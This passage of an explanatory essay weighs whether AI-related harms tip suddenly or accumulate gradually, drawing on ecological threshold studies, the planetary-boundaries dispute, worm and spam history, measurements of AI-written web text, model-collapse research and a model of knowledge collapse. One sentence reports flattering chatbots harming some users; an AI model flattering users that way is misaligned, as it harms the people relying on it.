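Kulveit and colleagues accept that thresholds may exist. They list where human influence becomes "critically compromised" as an open research question, and their account contains feedback loops that could in principle run away. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby for rules that make replacement easier. When people expect AI to take over a skill, they invest less in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. But Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong these loops are, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis has the same gap. Their argument is most convincing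 as a warning that the lack of a visible tipping point is poor evidence of safety.

### What ecological data show about thresholds

Much of the tipping view's appeal comes from ecology. Shallow lakes show that thresholds are real, but they may not be common enough to assume. A team led by the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand tested whether they are, using 4,601 measured effects from 36 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. Each effect came from comparing a disturbed site with an undisturbed one, for example by measuring plant growth with and without added fertiliser. The disturbances included warming, fishing, changes in land use and the loss of species.

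The team looked for three patterns.

- **A response that changes as the pressure grows.** This appeared in 23 of the 36 datasets, but gradual damage would produce it too.
- **A jump in the spread of responses at some level of pressure.** Near a threshold, some ecosystems should have tipped and others not, so results should vary more. The spread changed significantly in 8 datasets, but only 3 of those fitted a threshold. They covered mammals and land use, corals and warming, and soil microbes and fertiliser.
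- **Responses that fall into two separate groups, tipped and untipped.** This appeared in none of the datasets.

Even the lowest levels of pressure in the pooled data changed some ecosystem measures more than fivefold, so the data showed no obvious safe level. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a press release about the study, Hillebrand warned that waiting for clear tipping points risks overlooking small changes that add up, as people gradually forget what a healthy ecosystem looks like.

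A smooth average can hide thresholds, however. If the first of 100 lakes turns murky at 51 units of phosphorus, the next at 52, and so on up to 150, then one more lake turns murky with each unit added across all the lakes. The number of murky lakes rises in a straight line, although every lake changes suddenly. When Hillebrand's team ran their tests on artificial data, modest random variation was also enough to hide thresholds they had built into it. A threshold that shifts with other conditions, like the one Abrams and colleagues describe for the Amazon, is even harder to find in real measurements.

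Critics made this point in a reply in the same journal and argued that knowing a threshold might exist can make people more careful even when nobody can locate it. Hillebrand's team answered that studies that find no threshold are less likely to be published, so you can't tell from a list of known thresholds how common they are.

Longer records may show something different, since most of the experiments covered no more than tens of generations of the organisms involved. *Special feature*, an overview of research on long-term ecological records, reports several cases in which ecosystems reorganised in response to outside pressure. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* describes threshold responses as common but difficult to predict.

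The study therefore leaves open how many ecosystems have thresholds. But it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that a particular system can tip, and the evidence has to come from that system. An analogy with lakes doesn't show that the web or public knowledge can tip.

### The dispute over planetary boundaries

The planetary boundaries framework, the model for Thomä and Caldecott's silicon boundaries, has met similar criticism. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, attacked its limit on extinctions, which was ten times the natural rate. Humans already cause extinctions at 100 to 1,000 times that rate. Montoya and colleagues asked why passing any particular rate should make the planet collapse. When Polynesians settled Hawaii, they wiped out so many species that the extinction rate for the whole world would have looked exceptional for decades,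 yet it is hard to see how the loss of species from a few islands could bring down ecosystems elsewhere. (Montoya and Donohue also worked on Hillebrand's study, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.)

They also feared that the framework would encourage bad policy. Politicians who hear of a "safe operating space" may feel free to use all of it, and if the planet isn't visibly collapsing, they may conclude that they can carry on. In Europe, advice meant to keep forests from reaching a tipping point in timber production recommended more thinning and planting hardier trees, which put old-growth forest at risk. Hillebrand's team later described something similar in fishing, where regulators regularly allow larger catches than scientists recommend and choose a figure near the top when scientists give a range.

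Johan Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen, the framework's main authors, replied in November 2017, before the criticism appeared in print. In Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017), they said that a boundary is not a tipping point and that they had never claimed a global tipping point for biodiversity. They assume that most of the framework's processes have no global threshold, but they consider thresholds in individual ecosystems well established. They answered the concern about complacency by arguing that any target could cause it, including the goal of protecting 17% of the world's land, which Montoya and colleagues had praised.

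The exchange went on for two more rounds. In *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm quoted the other side's comparison of a tipping point to a cliff and a boundary to a fence near it, and objected that the revised biodiversity boundary still had no defined units. In *A doubly frustrating exchange*, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen (2018) referred them to a 2015 paper that gives a control variable, a boundary and a zone of uncertainty for each process. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman have since renewed the criticism in *Science Advances*, calling the changing versions of the biodiversity boundary misleading.

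Rockström and colleagues are right that a limit can be useful without a threshold. Speed limits save lives, although there is no speed at which driving suddenly becomes deadly. But a limit is harder to set without a threshold, because it then depends on how much harm people are willing to accept, and measurements alone can't settle that. The same difficulty applies to silicon boundaries.

The 2017 reply also gives a good example of repair. By the framework's measure, the world crossed the boundary for the ozone layer in the late 1980s. Countries then phased out the chemicals responsible under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and the damage faded enough for the ozone layer to return to the safe side of the boundary.

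### Do the gradual scenarios leave out resistance?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe ignore this kind of correction. In the accounts of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes matters worse, and society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Their decision depends partly on what they believe. Customers who think a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who fear AI might likewise organise against it before it causes the harm they fear.

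This criticism isn't entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss elections, strikes, protests and disobedient soldiers at some length and argue that AI would weaken all of them. But they say little about how hard people would push back while they still could. Jedlička does not expect resistance to make the transition smooth. Conflict over AI could itself cause a sudden break in society, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

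### AI as normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for adaptation. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the stages of this process with an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use it widely is diffusion. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

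Narayanan and Kapoor stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it. Before a new model can change a hospital, somebody has to build a product, staff have to learn to use it, and managers and regulators may have to change their rules. These steps can take a very long time. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Each delay gives people a chance to notice a problem and correct it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, but rapid adoption with little supervision would count against it.

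Narayanan and Kapoor favour building resilience over trying to prevent every harm in advance, because AI's social effects are so hard to predict. For example, the spread of AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users surprised most observers.

Slow diffusion offers little protection against deliberate misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and on how well society prepares. They were responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted much of their economic argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but thought AI dangerous enough to justify restricting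 what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grids find their security flaws, and screen synthetic biology orders more carefully.

They also admit that the US government has done little of this. Resilience needs many agencies and organisations to act together, while the president alone can give an order to a few AI companies. Their evidence shows that society could build better defences, but whether it will is much less certain.

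Slow diffusion also doesn't rebut Kulveit and colleagues, who describe an erosion of human influence that could itself take decades. Extra time helps only if people keep the power to use it. If each round of automation leaves voters and workers with less leverage, they may become less able to address the problem even as they understand it better.

### What worms and spam show about repair

Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as their main precedent. Worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, caused billions of dollars in damage. For a while attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

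A computer worm is a clear example of damage that causes more damage. Suppose an infected computer reaches 20 others before somebody cleans it. If half of them are vulnerable, it infects 10, and the worm spreads explosively. If software updates reduce the vulnerable share to 4%, it infects only 0.8 on average, and the outbreak dies out. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this kind of protection came from better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster fixes, and rewards for people who reported flaws. Governments didn't have to restrict access to computers or the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition wasn't smooth or painless. Still, it shows that people can contain a process whose loop gain starts well above 1.

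Email spam, which many people once expected to ruin email, is a more familiar comparison. Spam overuses a commons much as debris does, because sending a million messages costs a spammer very little, while the recipients and their email providers bear most of the burden. Spammers are still active, but email survived because providers learned to filter out most spam before anybody saw it.

Suppose 90 of every 100 messages are spam and a filter catches 99% of it. About one spam message then gets through for every ten genuine ones. If spammers find a trick that lowers the catch rate to 90%, nine get through, even though they are sending no more spam than before. Email therefore depends on providers continually improving their filters, much as satellites in crowded orbits have to keep dodging one another. Users also have to accept losing an occasional genuine message.

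Spam is weaker evidence than worms against the tipping view, because most spam messages don't create further spam. The control of spam shows that institutions can contain a constant source of harm, which is easier than stopping harm that multiplies. Email providers also had a good reason to pay for controlling spam, since customers could leave if their inboxes filled with junk, but nobody has the same incentive to clean up the public web as a whole.

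Kulveit and colleagues draw a less hopeful lesson from this history. They count mass spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction among the dangers that society came to understand "slowly and painfully". They argue that AI will bring subtler dangers, such as realistic deepfakes and persuasive bots, possibly faster than people can learn to recognise them. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have enough time to learn from experience.

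### Questions that divide the three views

Which view fits may differ from one AI failure to another. The answers to four questions would help to decide.

1. **Is the loop gain above 1?** The tipping view needs it to be, at least beyond some point. The gradual view doesn't, because steady pressure can do great harm without any runaway process. Worms show that the gain can also change, so an estimate has to include the defences people already have in place.
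2. **Is there a threshold?** A smooth average across many websites or AI models wouldn't rule one out, because each might tip at a different level.
3. **Does the damage outlast its cause?** Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both think it could, for different reasons. In her scenario a society loses the resilience it needs to recover, while in theirs people lose the power to change course. The ozone layer is a case where removing the cause worked.
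4. **Does repair keep pace?** Narayanan and Kapoor think it can if governments and companies invest in it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it, because AI could weaken the people and institutions that would have to do the repairing. Success so far wouldn't settle the matter, since a filter that works today can fail when the spammers change their methods.

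## AI-written text on the web and the models trained on it

People publish web pages written by AI models, crawlers copy those pages into archives, and developers use the archives to train new models, which people then use to write more pages. A fault in one model's output can therefore enter the training data of later models, much as fragments of one satellite can break up another. Researchers fear that this loop will lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety as successive generations of models are trained on the output of earlier ones.

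Unlike debris, AI text on the web doesn't itself create more of it; people publish it because the tools are cheap and useful. But faults in the text could reinforce themselves as new models learn and reproduce them. The AI share of the web matters because it affects how much of a new model's training data contains those faults.

### How much of the web AI now writes

The most thorough measurement comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study examined 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of main text, from 71 Common Crawl scans between January 2019 and August 2026. Common Crawl is an open archive of the public web that many developers use for training data. A page counted as AI text if a language model had written it or revised a person's draft.

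A simple random sample would have contained very few pages from the best-known sites. The team therefore sorted web domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. They took all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier and a random sample from each other tier, picked pages at random within each chosen domain, and weighted the results to match the whole archive.

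AI detectors miss some AI pages and wrongly flag some human ones, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that AI wrote. Suppose a detector catches 70% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If it flags 20% of a sample, the true AI share p satisfies 0.70p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.20, which gives about 23%. Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to two detectors that work in different ways. They counted any flag on a page from before 2022 as a false alarm, since almost none of those pages came from a language model. The main detector's false alarm rate was 4.5% on English pages but 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language, so a single correction for the whole web would have been badly wrong.

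The team estimated how much AI text the detectors miss by using collections of text whose origin was known. This is the weaker half of the correction because the main detector caught only 36% of the AI text in languages other than English, and the test material for those languages came from models of about 2023. The two detectors also tended to miss the same English texts, which biases the estimate downwards.

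Visokay and colleagues put the corrected AI share at about 24% of pages in August 2026, with a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

AI text is spread unevenly across the web. It appears on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier of sites, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central tier, which includes dog-walking services and roofing contractors. The two least central tiers account for almost four-fifths of the increase since 2021. About 33% of English-only pages contain AI text, compared with 17% of pages with no English. AI text appears on nearly 30% of pages at .com addresses and about 6% at .gov and .edu addresses. Most of these gaps remain among pages of similar type. A developer who favours central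 and institutional sites will therefore collect much less AI text than one who takes whatever the crawler finds.

### Why a plateau in new articles doesn't contradict this

Data from the marketing firm Graphite, which Visokay and colleagues discuss, look quite different. In them, the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply at first and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026.

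Both findings can be right, because Graphite counted only new articles while Visokay and colleagues counted all the pages in each scan, old and new. Suppose a quarter of the pages in a scan are new each year, and the AI share of new pages climbs steadily from zero to 50% over two years and then stays there. The AI share of all pages is about 12% when the plateau begins, 21% a year later and 28% a year after that. It grows by almost 10 points in the first year of the plateau, compared with about 6 points a year during the climb. The recent acceleration in the AI share of all pages is therefore compatible with a level AI share of new articles.

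The example also predicts that growth will slow as the total approaches 50%. If it keeps accelerating, something outside Graphite's data must be contributing. The likely candidates are shop and business pages, pages in other languages, and old pages that their owners revised with AI.

### How copying loses information

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes three kinds of error that a model picks up when it is trained on another model's output. The finite sample of training data leaves things out, the model may be too simple to represent the pattern in the data, and training may fail to find the best version of the model.

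Sampling error removes rare material first. If one document in 1,000 uses a certain dialect word, a sample of 1,000 documents has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained on a sample that misses the word won't write it, and a successor trained only on that model's output can't recover it. Common words are hardly ever lost this way. According to Xie and Hu, if no human text ever enters the process, the model eventually produces only one outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

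With a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) it's possible to calculate how fast variety goes. Draw 100 samples from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 samples from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, a standard method of fitting, chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. It puts the centre at the samples' average and sets the variance, a measure of spread, to their average squared distance from that centre. But samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the fitted variance is on average slightly too small:

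E[σ²(t+1)] = (1 − 1/n) × E[σ²(t)]

- σ²(t) is the variance of the curve in generation t.
- E[ ] means the expected value, the average over many repetitions of the whole chain.
- n is the number of samples, here 100.

Expected variance therefore falls by 1% in each generation. About 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500. A typical chain keeps less than the average, about 13% after 100 generations, because a few chains that by chance keep much more variance raise the average.

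This decline has no threshold, because each generation removes an expected 1% of the remaining variance. Larger samples slow the loss in proportion, so with 10,000 samples the variance takes 10,000 generations to fall to 37% of its original value. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found the loss of variance too slow to be much of a practical concern, but adds that the quality and variety of generated images deteriorate much faster.

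### Replacing old data and adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention in a 2024 paper. They warned that indiscriminate training on AI output causes "irreversible defects", a phrase that *Context Collapse* (2026) quotes in its survey of the field. Their work is part of the research on an extreme case in which each model trains entirely on the output of the one before. The bell curve calculation makes the same assumption, but new web pages mostly add to the old ones rather than replace them.

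The difference is large even when a model only has to estimate an average. Under replacement, each generation carries over all the earlier sampling errors and adds its own. After 100 generations, the expected squared error is 100 times that of a model trained once on real data.

Now suppose the developer keeps every batch. The second batch makes up half of the pool when it is added, the third a third, and the hundredth 1%, so each new error counts for less than the one before. Relative to the first, the squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error stays bounded even though real data have shrunk to 1% of the pool by the hundredth batch.

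Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved that accumulating data keeps the error bounded in linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships between variables. Shi and colleagues recount that the error can grow without limit in the same kind of model if the data is replaced instead. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points to later work showing that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

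### What a small share of AI text can do

A result by Dohmatob and colleagues sounds far more alarming. In what they call strong model collapse, even a small, fixed share of synthetic (model-generated) data stops performance from improving as the training set grows. Later papers differ on how small that share can be. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives 1%, while *Context Collapse* gives 0.1%.

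The kind of harm matters more here than the exact figure. Suppose 1% of the entries in a table of people's heights come from a faulty instrument that reads 10 cm too high. The average will be 0.1 cm too high however many entries you add, as long as the faulty share stays at 1%. Halving that share halves the error. The theorem concerns a more complicated model, but it describes a similar limit on what extra data can achieve. This limit is a problem for developers who rely on larger datasets to improve their models, but it doesn't mean that a model stops working once AI text passes 1%.

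Much of the disagreement in this field comes from different uses of the word "collapse". Some papers use it for vanishing variety, others for an error that grows without limit, and Dohmatob and colleagues for an error that stops shrinking. Only an error that grows without limit would be a runaway process, and that won't necessarily happen on a web with plenty of human text.

### Where the decline is smooth

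Later studies mix fresh human data into every round. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analysed diffusion models, the kind behind most image generators. In its set-up, a fraction α of each generation's training data is fresh and the rest comes from the current model. The paper found that an old error's contribution to the gap between the model and reality is multiplied by (1 − α)² in each generation. With 10% fresh data the factor is 0.81, so about 12% of the contribution remains after ten generations.

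This factor is a loop gain, so the sum from the debris example applies again. If every generation adds the same amount of new error, the total settles at 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that amount, which is about 1.3 times with 50% fresh data, 5 times with 10%, and 50 times with 1%. The damage rises steeply but smoothly as fresh data runs out. The formula is approximate and applies only when each generation's error is small. In Khelifa and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the output remained stable after 20 generations with 90% fresh data. It spread out moderately with 50% and progressively dispersed with 10%.

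*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. Even if so, collapse may not have a sharp threshold. A proof that models are stable above some level of human data doesn't show that they fail suddenly below it.

Shi and colleagues also found a smooth decline, although they describe it as a transition "from generalization to memorization", which suggests a tipping point. They trained a series of image models, each on the previous model's output, starting from up to 32,768 small photographs. Early models generated new images, while later ones mostly copied their training images. Novelty, measured as the average distance between a generated image and the closest training image, fell almost exponentially from round to round, as the variance does in the bell curve example. It fell more slowly when the starting set was larger.

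The evidence on language models comes from small models. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues ran models through six stages. At each stage, the newest model regenerated the entire dataset and the researchers then added an equal portion of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. With fewer than six stages, they couldn't reliably observe collapse. The test is also harsher than the real web, where AI text does not overwrite every older page.

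They then changed the training method so that the model ignored words it could already predict with high confidence, since those are more likely to be machine-written. These models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data, so the amount of AI text that does serious harm depends partly on how developers train their models.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports something like a threshold. Du, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters on mixtures with 0% to 50% synthetic examples, in steps of 10 points. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline up to a 20% share and fell by 8% to 15% beyond 30%. I would not rely much on these numbers, because steps of 10 points are too coarse to distinguish a sudden drop from a steepening decline, the study covered at most three rounds, and Du and colleagues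 misdescribe Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generation.

### A sharp boundary when models learn from one another

All these studies follow a single chain of models, whereas the web mixes the output of many. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents the models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. A source that never changes, such as a supply of human data or a model that nobody retrains, counts as stable. A model counts as collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

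They proved that a model collapses if and only if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that gets no data from a stable source, even indirectly. Suppose three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns mainly from human text but also from the output of one of the three. The fourth model collapses too, even if human text makes up 90% of its data, because it keeps taking in a share of an error that grows without limit.

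Adding one link can make a whole network of models collapse. Suppose model A never retrains, model B learns only from A, and several others learn from both. All of them are stable. If A then starts learning from B, the two learn only from each other and no longer have a fixed source. Every model that learns from them collapses, including one that also trains on human text.

This threshold is real, but it depends on which sources each model learns from, not on the AI share of the web. The network crosses it only when isolation from human text is complete. If A took a fixed portion of its data from human text in every round, the whole network would be stable again. A model trained on a web crawl gets human text automatically as long as people keep publishing it. The danger is greater in closed groups of models. Wu and colleagues mention medical records, where developers use synthetic data because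 privacy rules keep them from accessing the real data.

Even there, the proof describes what happens as the number of training rounds goes to infinity. It doesn't show that an isolated group would fail within the few generations that matter to a developer.

### What developers do about it

Developers filter web text before they train on it. If 24% of the pages in a crawl are AI text, a filter that catches 70% of AI pages and wrongly removes 5% of human ones would reduce the AI share to about 9%. If it caught only 36% of the AI pages, the share would be about 18%. As with spam, filtering protects the training data only as long as detection keeps up with the models.

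Filtering also carries a risk. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores batches of text by how far they differ from human writing that predates widespread AI use. It checks for a narrower vocabulary, missing rare phrases, and unusual agreement between several language models about how predictable the text is. Legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are hard to judge this way because they are repetitive even when people write them. In a small training test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from the AI text, so they couldn't tell whether removing it would help. They did find a risk of harm from removing more text than was contaminated.

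AI text can also be useful in training. Developers deliberately train small models on the output of larger ones, and they can keep only the answers that pass an outside check, such as a test of whether a maths solution is correct. The check adds information that the model didn't supply, so this differs from indiscriminately collecting chatbot text from the web.

Training data has improved overall even as the web has filled with AI text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer datasets let a model reach a given score with about a twelfth of the computing power, while newer model designs reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. The benchmarks were fairly easy, and the experiment doesn't show how good the 2025 dataset would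 have been without AI pages, but better collection and filtering more than made up for any harm those pages did.

### What the falling loss shows

The largest models aren't visibly getting worse either. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explaining that he wanted developers to use the measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

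The evaluation group METR analysed the 13 models in the data. Its paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) attributes much of the change to OpenAI applying two years of improvements at once, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. That would make the acceleration less remarkable, but the loss would still have fallen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's loss has fallen over time too.

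These curves are strong evidence against a general collapse that makes each new model worse than the last, but much weaker evidence against harm from AI text on the web. OpenAI measured average loss on code from its own codebase. Model collapse should damage rare material first, and a model can forget dialect words or minor historical figures while getting better at predicting that code. More computing power and better methods could also hide some damage by improving the models faster than AI text harms them.

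A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on a full crawl and the other on the same crawl with the AI-written pages removed. Researchers could then compare them on rare subjects, small languages and unusual styles, using text written before 2022.

### Applying the three tests

**Self-reinforcing feedback.** Faults in AI-written text return to models through training data, but at present they probably shrink on each pass. If a model passes on the faults in its data unchanged, the loop gain equals the AI share of that data, about 0.24 for an unfiltered crawl. The faults then level off at about 1.3 times what each generation adds. Training might also exaggerate inherited faults, for example by favouring phrases that are already common, but it would have to multiply them by more than four in every generation to bring the gain above 1.

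This margin shrinks as the AI share rises. At 50%, doubling the faults would be enough to create a runaway loop, and at 90%, exaggerating them by about 11% would be enough. These figures are rough because they treat the web as one well-mixed pool and assume that every AI page carries the latest model's faults. Still, they suggest how a slow rise in the AI share could eventually create such a loop. No study discussed here has measured how much a large model trained on the web exaggerates faults.

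The only well-established sharp threshold is the one Wu and colleagues proved for models cut off from any stable source of data. In the bell curve, the diffusion models and the image experiments, damage builds up smoothly. Different languages or subjects might still tip at different points, just as individual lakes can tip while their average changes smoothly, but nobody has shown that they do. A 24% share of AI text is therefore not evidence that the web is near a tipping point.

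Xie and Hu's description of collapse as "generally considered irreversible" and recovery as "nearly impossible" is true of a chain of models that never receives outside data. But a developer can discard a bad model and train another on text from before the damage. Fresh data also gradually repairs a damaged chain. In Khelifa and colleagues' formula, the repair starts as soon as the fresh data arrives. The AI share doesn't have to fall far below the level at which the damage began, so there is no hysteresis.

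AI-written pages stay online until their owners remove them, and no one is responsible for cleaning up the web as a whole. On Abrams and colleagues' scale, this contamination is practically difficult to reverse, while the damage to models is reversible with intervention. Repairing models requires human writing, though, and old text can't supply knowledge of anything that happened after it was written, so the repair works only if people keep publishing what they know.

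## Whether people stop contributing to and trusting shared knowledge

A programmer with a broken script can post it on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, or ask a chatbot. The chatbot usually answers sooner, but nobody else can read the exchange. If most people choose the chatbot, the public sources that both people and AI models learn from could stop growing and slowly go out of date. The extreme outcome is knowledge collapse, a stable state in which people no longer produce the general knowledge that good decisions depend on.

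### How good advice could erode knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which this can happen even though everyone behaves sensibly. The model has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to a whole community, such as how a disease works. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both, and general knowledge increases what people gain from studying their own case.

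1. People decide how much effort to put into learning. Their reward is a better understanding of their own case.
2. The same effort adds a little to general knowledge. A doctor who works through a hard case may learn something that helps other doctors, but nobody takes that benefit to others into account when deciding how hard to work.
3. AI gives each person advice about their own case. Their own effort now gains them less, so they make less of it.
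4. The community pools the general knowledge that people produced and hands it to the next cohort. Meanwhile the world changes, and part of the old knowledge goes out of date.

A cohort that inherits less general knowledge gains less from studying its own cases, so it makes less effort and passes on less again. The stock of general knowledge follows this rule:

1 / X(t+1) = 1 / (X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

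- X(t) is the stock in period t, in units of precision (one divided by the variance of the community's shared estimate).
- E(t) is the community's total effort, and λ is the precision that each unit of effort adds.
- Σ² is the drift variance, which represents how much the world changes in a period.

With a drift variance of 0.1, a stock X of 5 needs 5 units of new precision each period to hold steady. The new precision raises the stock to 10, which lowers 1/X to 0.1, and drift then raises 1/X to 0.2, returning the stock to 5. If all effort stops, 1/X rises by 0.1 each period and reaches 1.2 after ten, when the stock is about 0.83. Over those ten periods, the chance that a person's general estimate is close enough to be useful drops from 97% to 64%. Acemoglu and colleagues don't say how long a period is, so ten periods could be ten years or several generations.

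### When collapse is stable

Effort e has a disutility of e^α/α, where α is greater than 1. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is the percentage change in effort for each 1% change in the reward, so people respond more strongly to the reward when α is lower. Collapse is stable if the elasticity is above 4 (α below 1.25). At an elasticity of exactly 4, a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

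The number 4 comes from the model's behavior when the stock is close to zero. The new precision needed to maintain a small stock is roughly Σ²X², so halving the stock cuts the requirement to a quarter. The reward for learning shrinks with the square root of the stock, and the elasticity determines how much effort falls in response. At an elasticity of 2, halving the stock leaves half the effort, more than the quarter required, so knowledge recovers. At an elasticity of 6, it leaves only an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

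If the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap. Any positive stock of knowledge returns to a single high level, although more accurate AI lowers that level smoothly. This version fits the gradual view better than the tipping view.

When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on how much knowledge the community starts with and how accurate the AI is. In a simplified version of the model, suppose the elasticity is 6, the drift variance is 0.1, and people's own effort adds little to what they already know about their case. Each cohort then adds 5.83 × (r × G)⁶ units of precision, where r is the share of the reward for learning that remains once AI gives advice, and G is the chance that a general estimate is close enough. With the constant 5.83, the stock of knowledge settles at 5 when AI takes away none of the reward.

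| Cut in the reward for learning | Stock below which knowledge collapses | Stock at which it otherwise settles | Loop gain at the settled stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 5.0 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.84 |
| 25% | Collapses from any level | None | None |

The loop gain here is the share of a small loss that is still missing one period later. As AI gets more accurate, the collapse threshold rises and the settled stock falls, so a smaller shock can tip the community into collapse. At a cut of about 24%, the threshold and the settled stock meet near 1. Beyond that point no high-knowledge state exists, and the long-run stock jumps from about 1 to zero, although the decline itself takes many periods.

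AI advice can therefore improve decisions at first and worsen them later. Acemoglu and colleagues find that welfare is highest when AI accuracy is limited, so they consider regulating accuracy.

### Assumptions behind the trap

Total collapse in the model depends on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. This is a strong assumption, because a patient who gets the right prescription benefits without understanding the disease. If knowing your own case had any value by itself, people would still make some effort to learn when there was no general knowledge. That effort would produce some general knowledge, so the stock couldn't stay at zero.

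They also assume that everyone in a cohort is alike and learns only for the private reward. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that some people preserve knowledge for other reasons. Drawing on research into why human women live long past childbearing age, Robbins argues that experienced people put much of their effort into those who depend on them. Senior doctors who train juniors would be a modern equivalent. AI advice doesn't remove their motive, so they steadily add to general knowledge.

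In the 20% case above, an inflow of only 0.01 units a period removes the trap. In the 25% case, the same inflow holds the stock near 1.2, although a fully informed cohort would add 5.83 units, more than 500 times as much. An inflow of 0.001 is too small to remove the trap in the 20% case, and a depleted stock would settle at about 0.14. Robbins's objection is strong, but it depends on new experts replacing today's, and there will eventually be fewer of them if beginners stop learning.

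Acemoglu and colleagues relax some of their assumptions. In one extension, general knowledge depends less tightly on private effort, so collapse requires a higher elasticity. If each 1% of extra effort adds only 0.5% to the public contribution, the elasticity has to exceed 8. In another extension, AI also helps the community pool what people learn. The high-knowledge stock still shrinks towards zero as AI accuracy grows without limit, unless pooling improves fast enough to compensate.

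No one knows whether any real community has an elasticity above 4. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this elasticity the model's "unmeasured linchpin" and expect it to vary by field, since licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors and lawyers learning. They propose measuring how people's public contributions change as employers introduce AI at different times. That would be useful, but it would measure how people respond to AI accuracy, while the condition for collapse depends on how they respond to the reward for learning.

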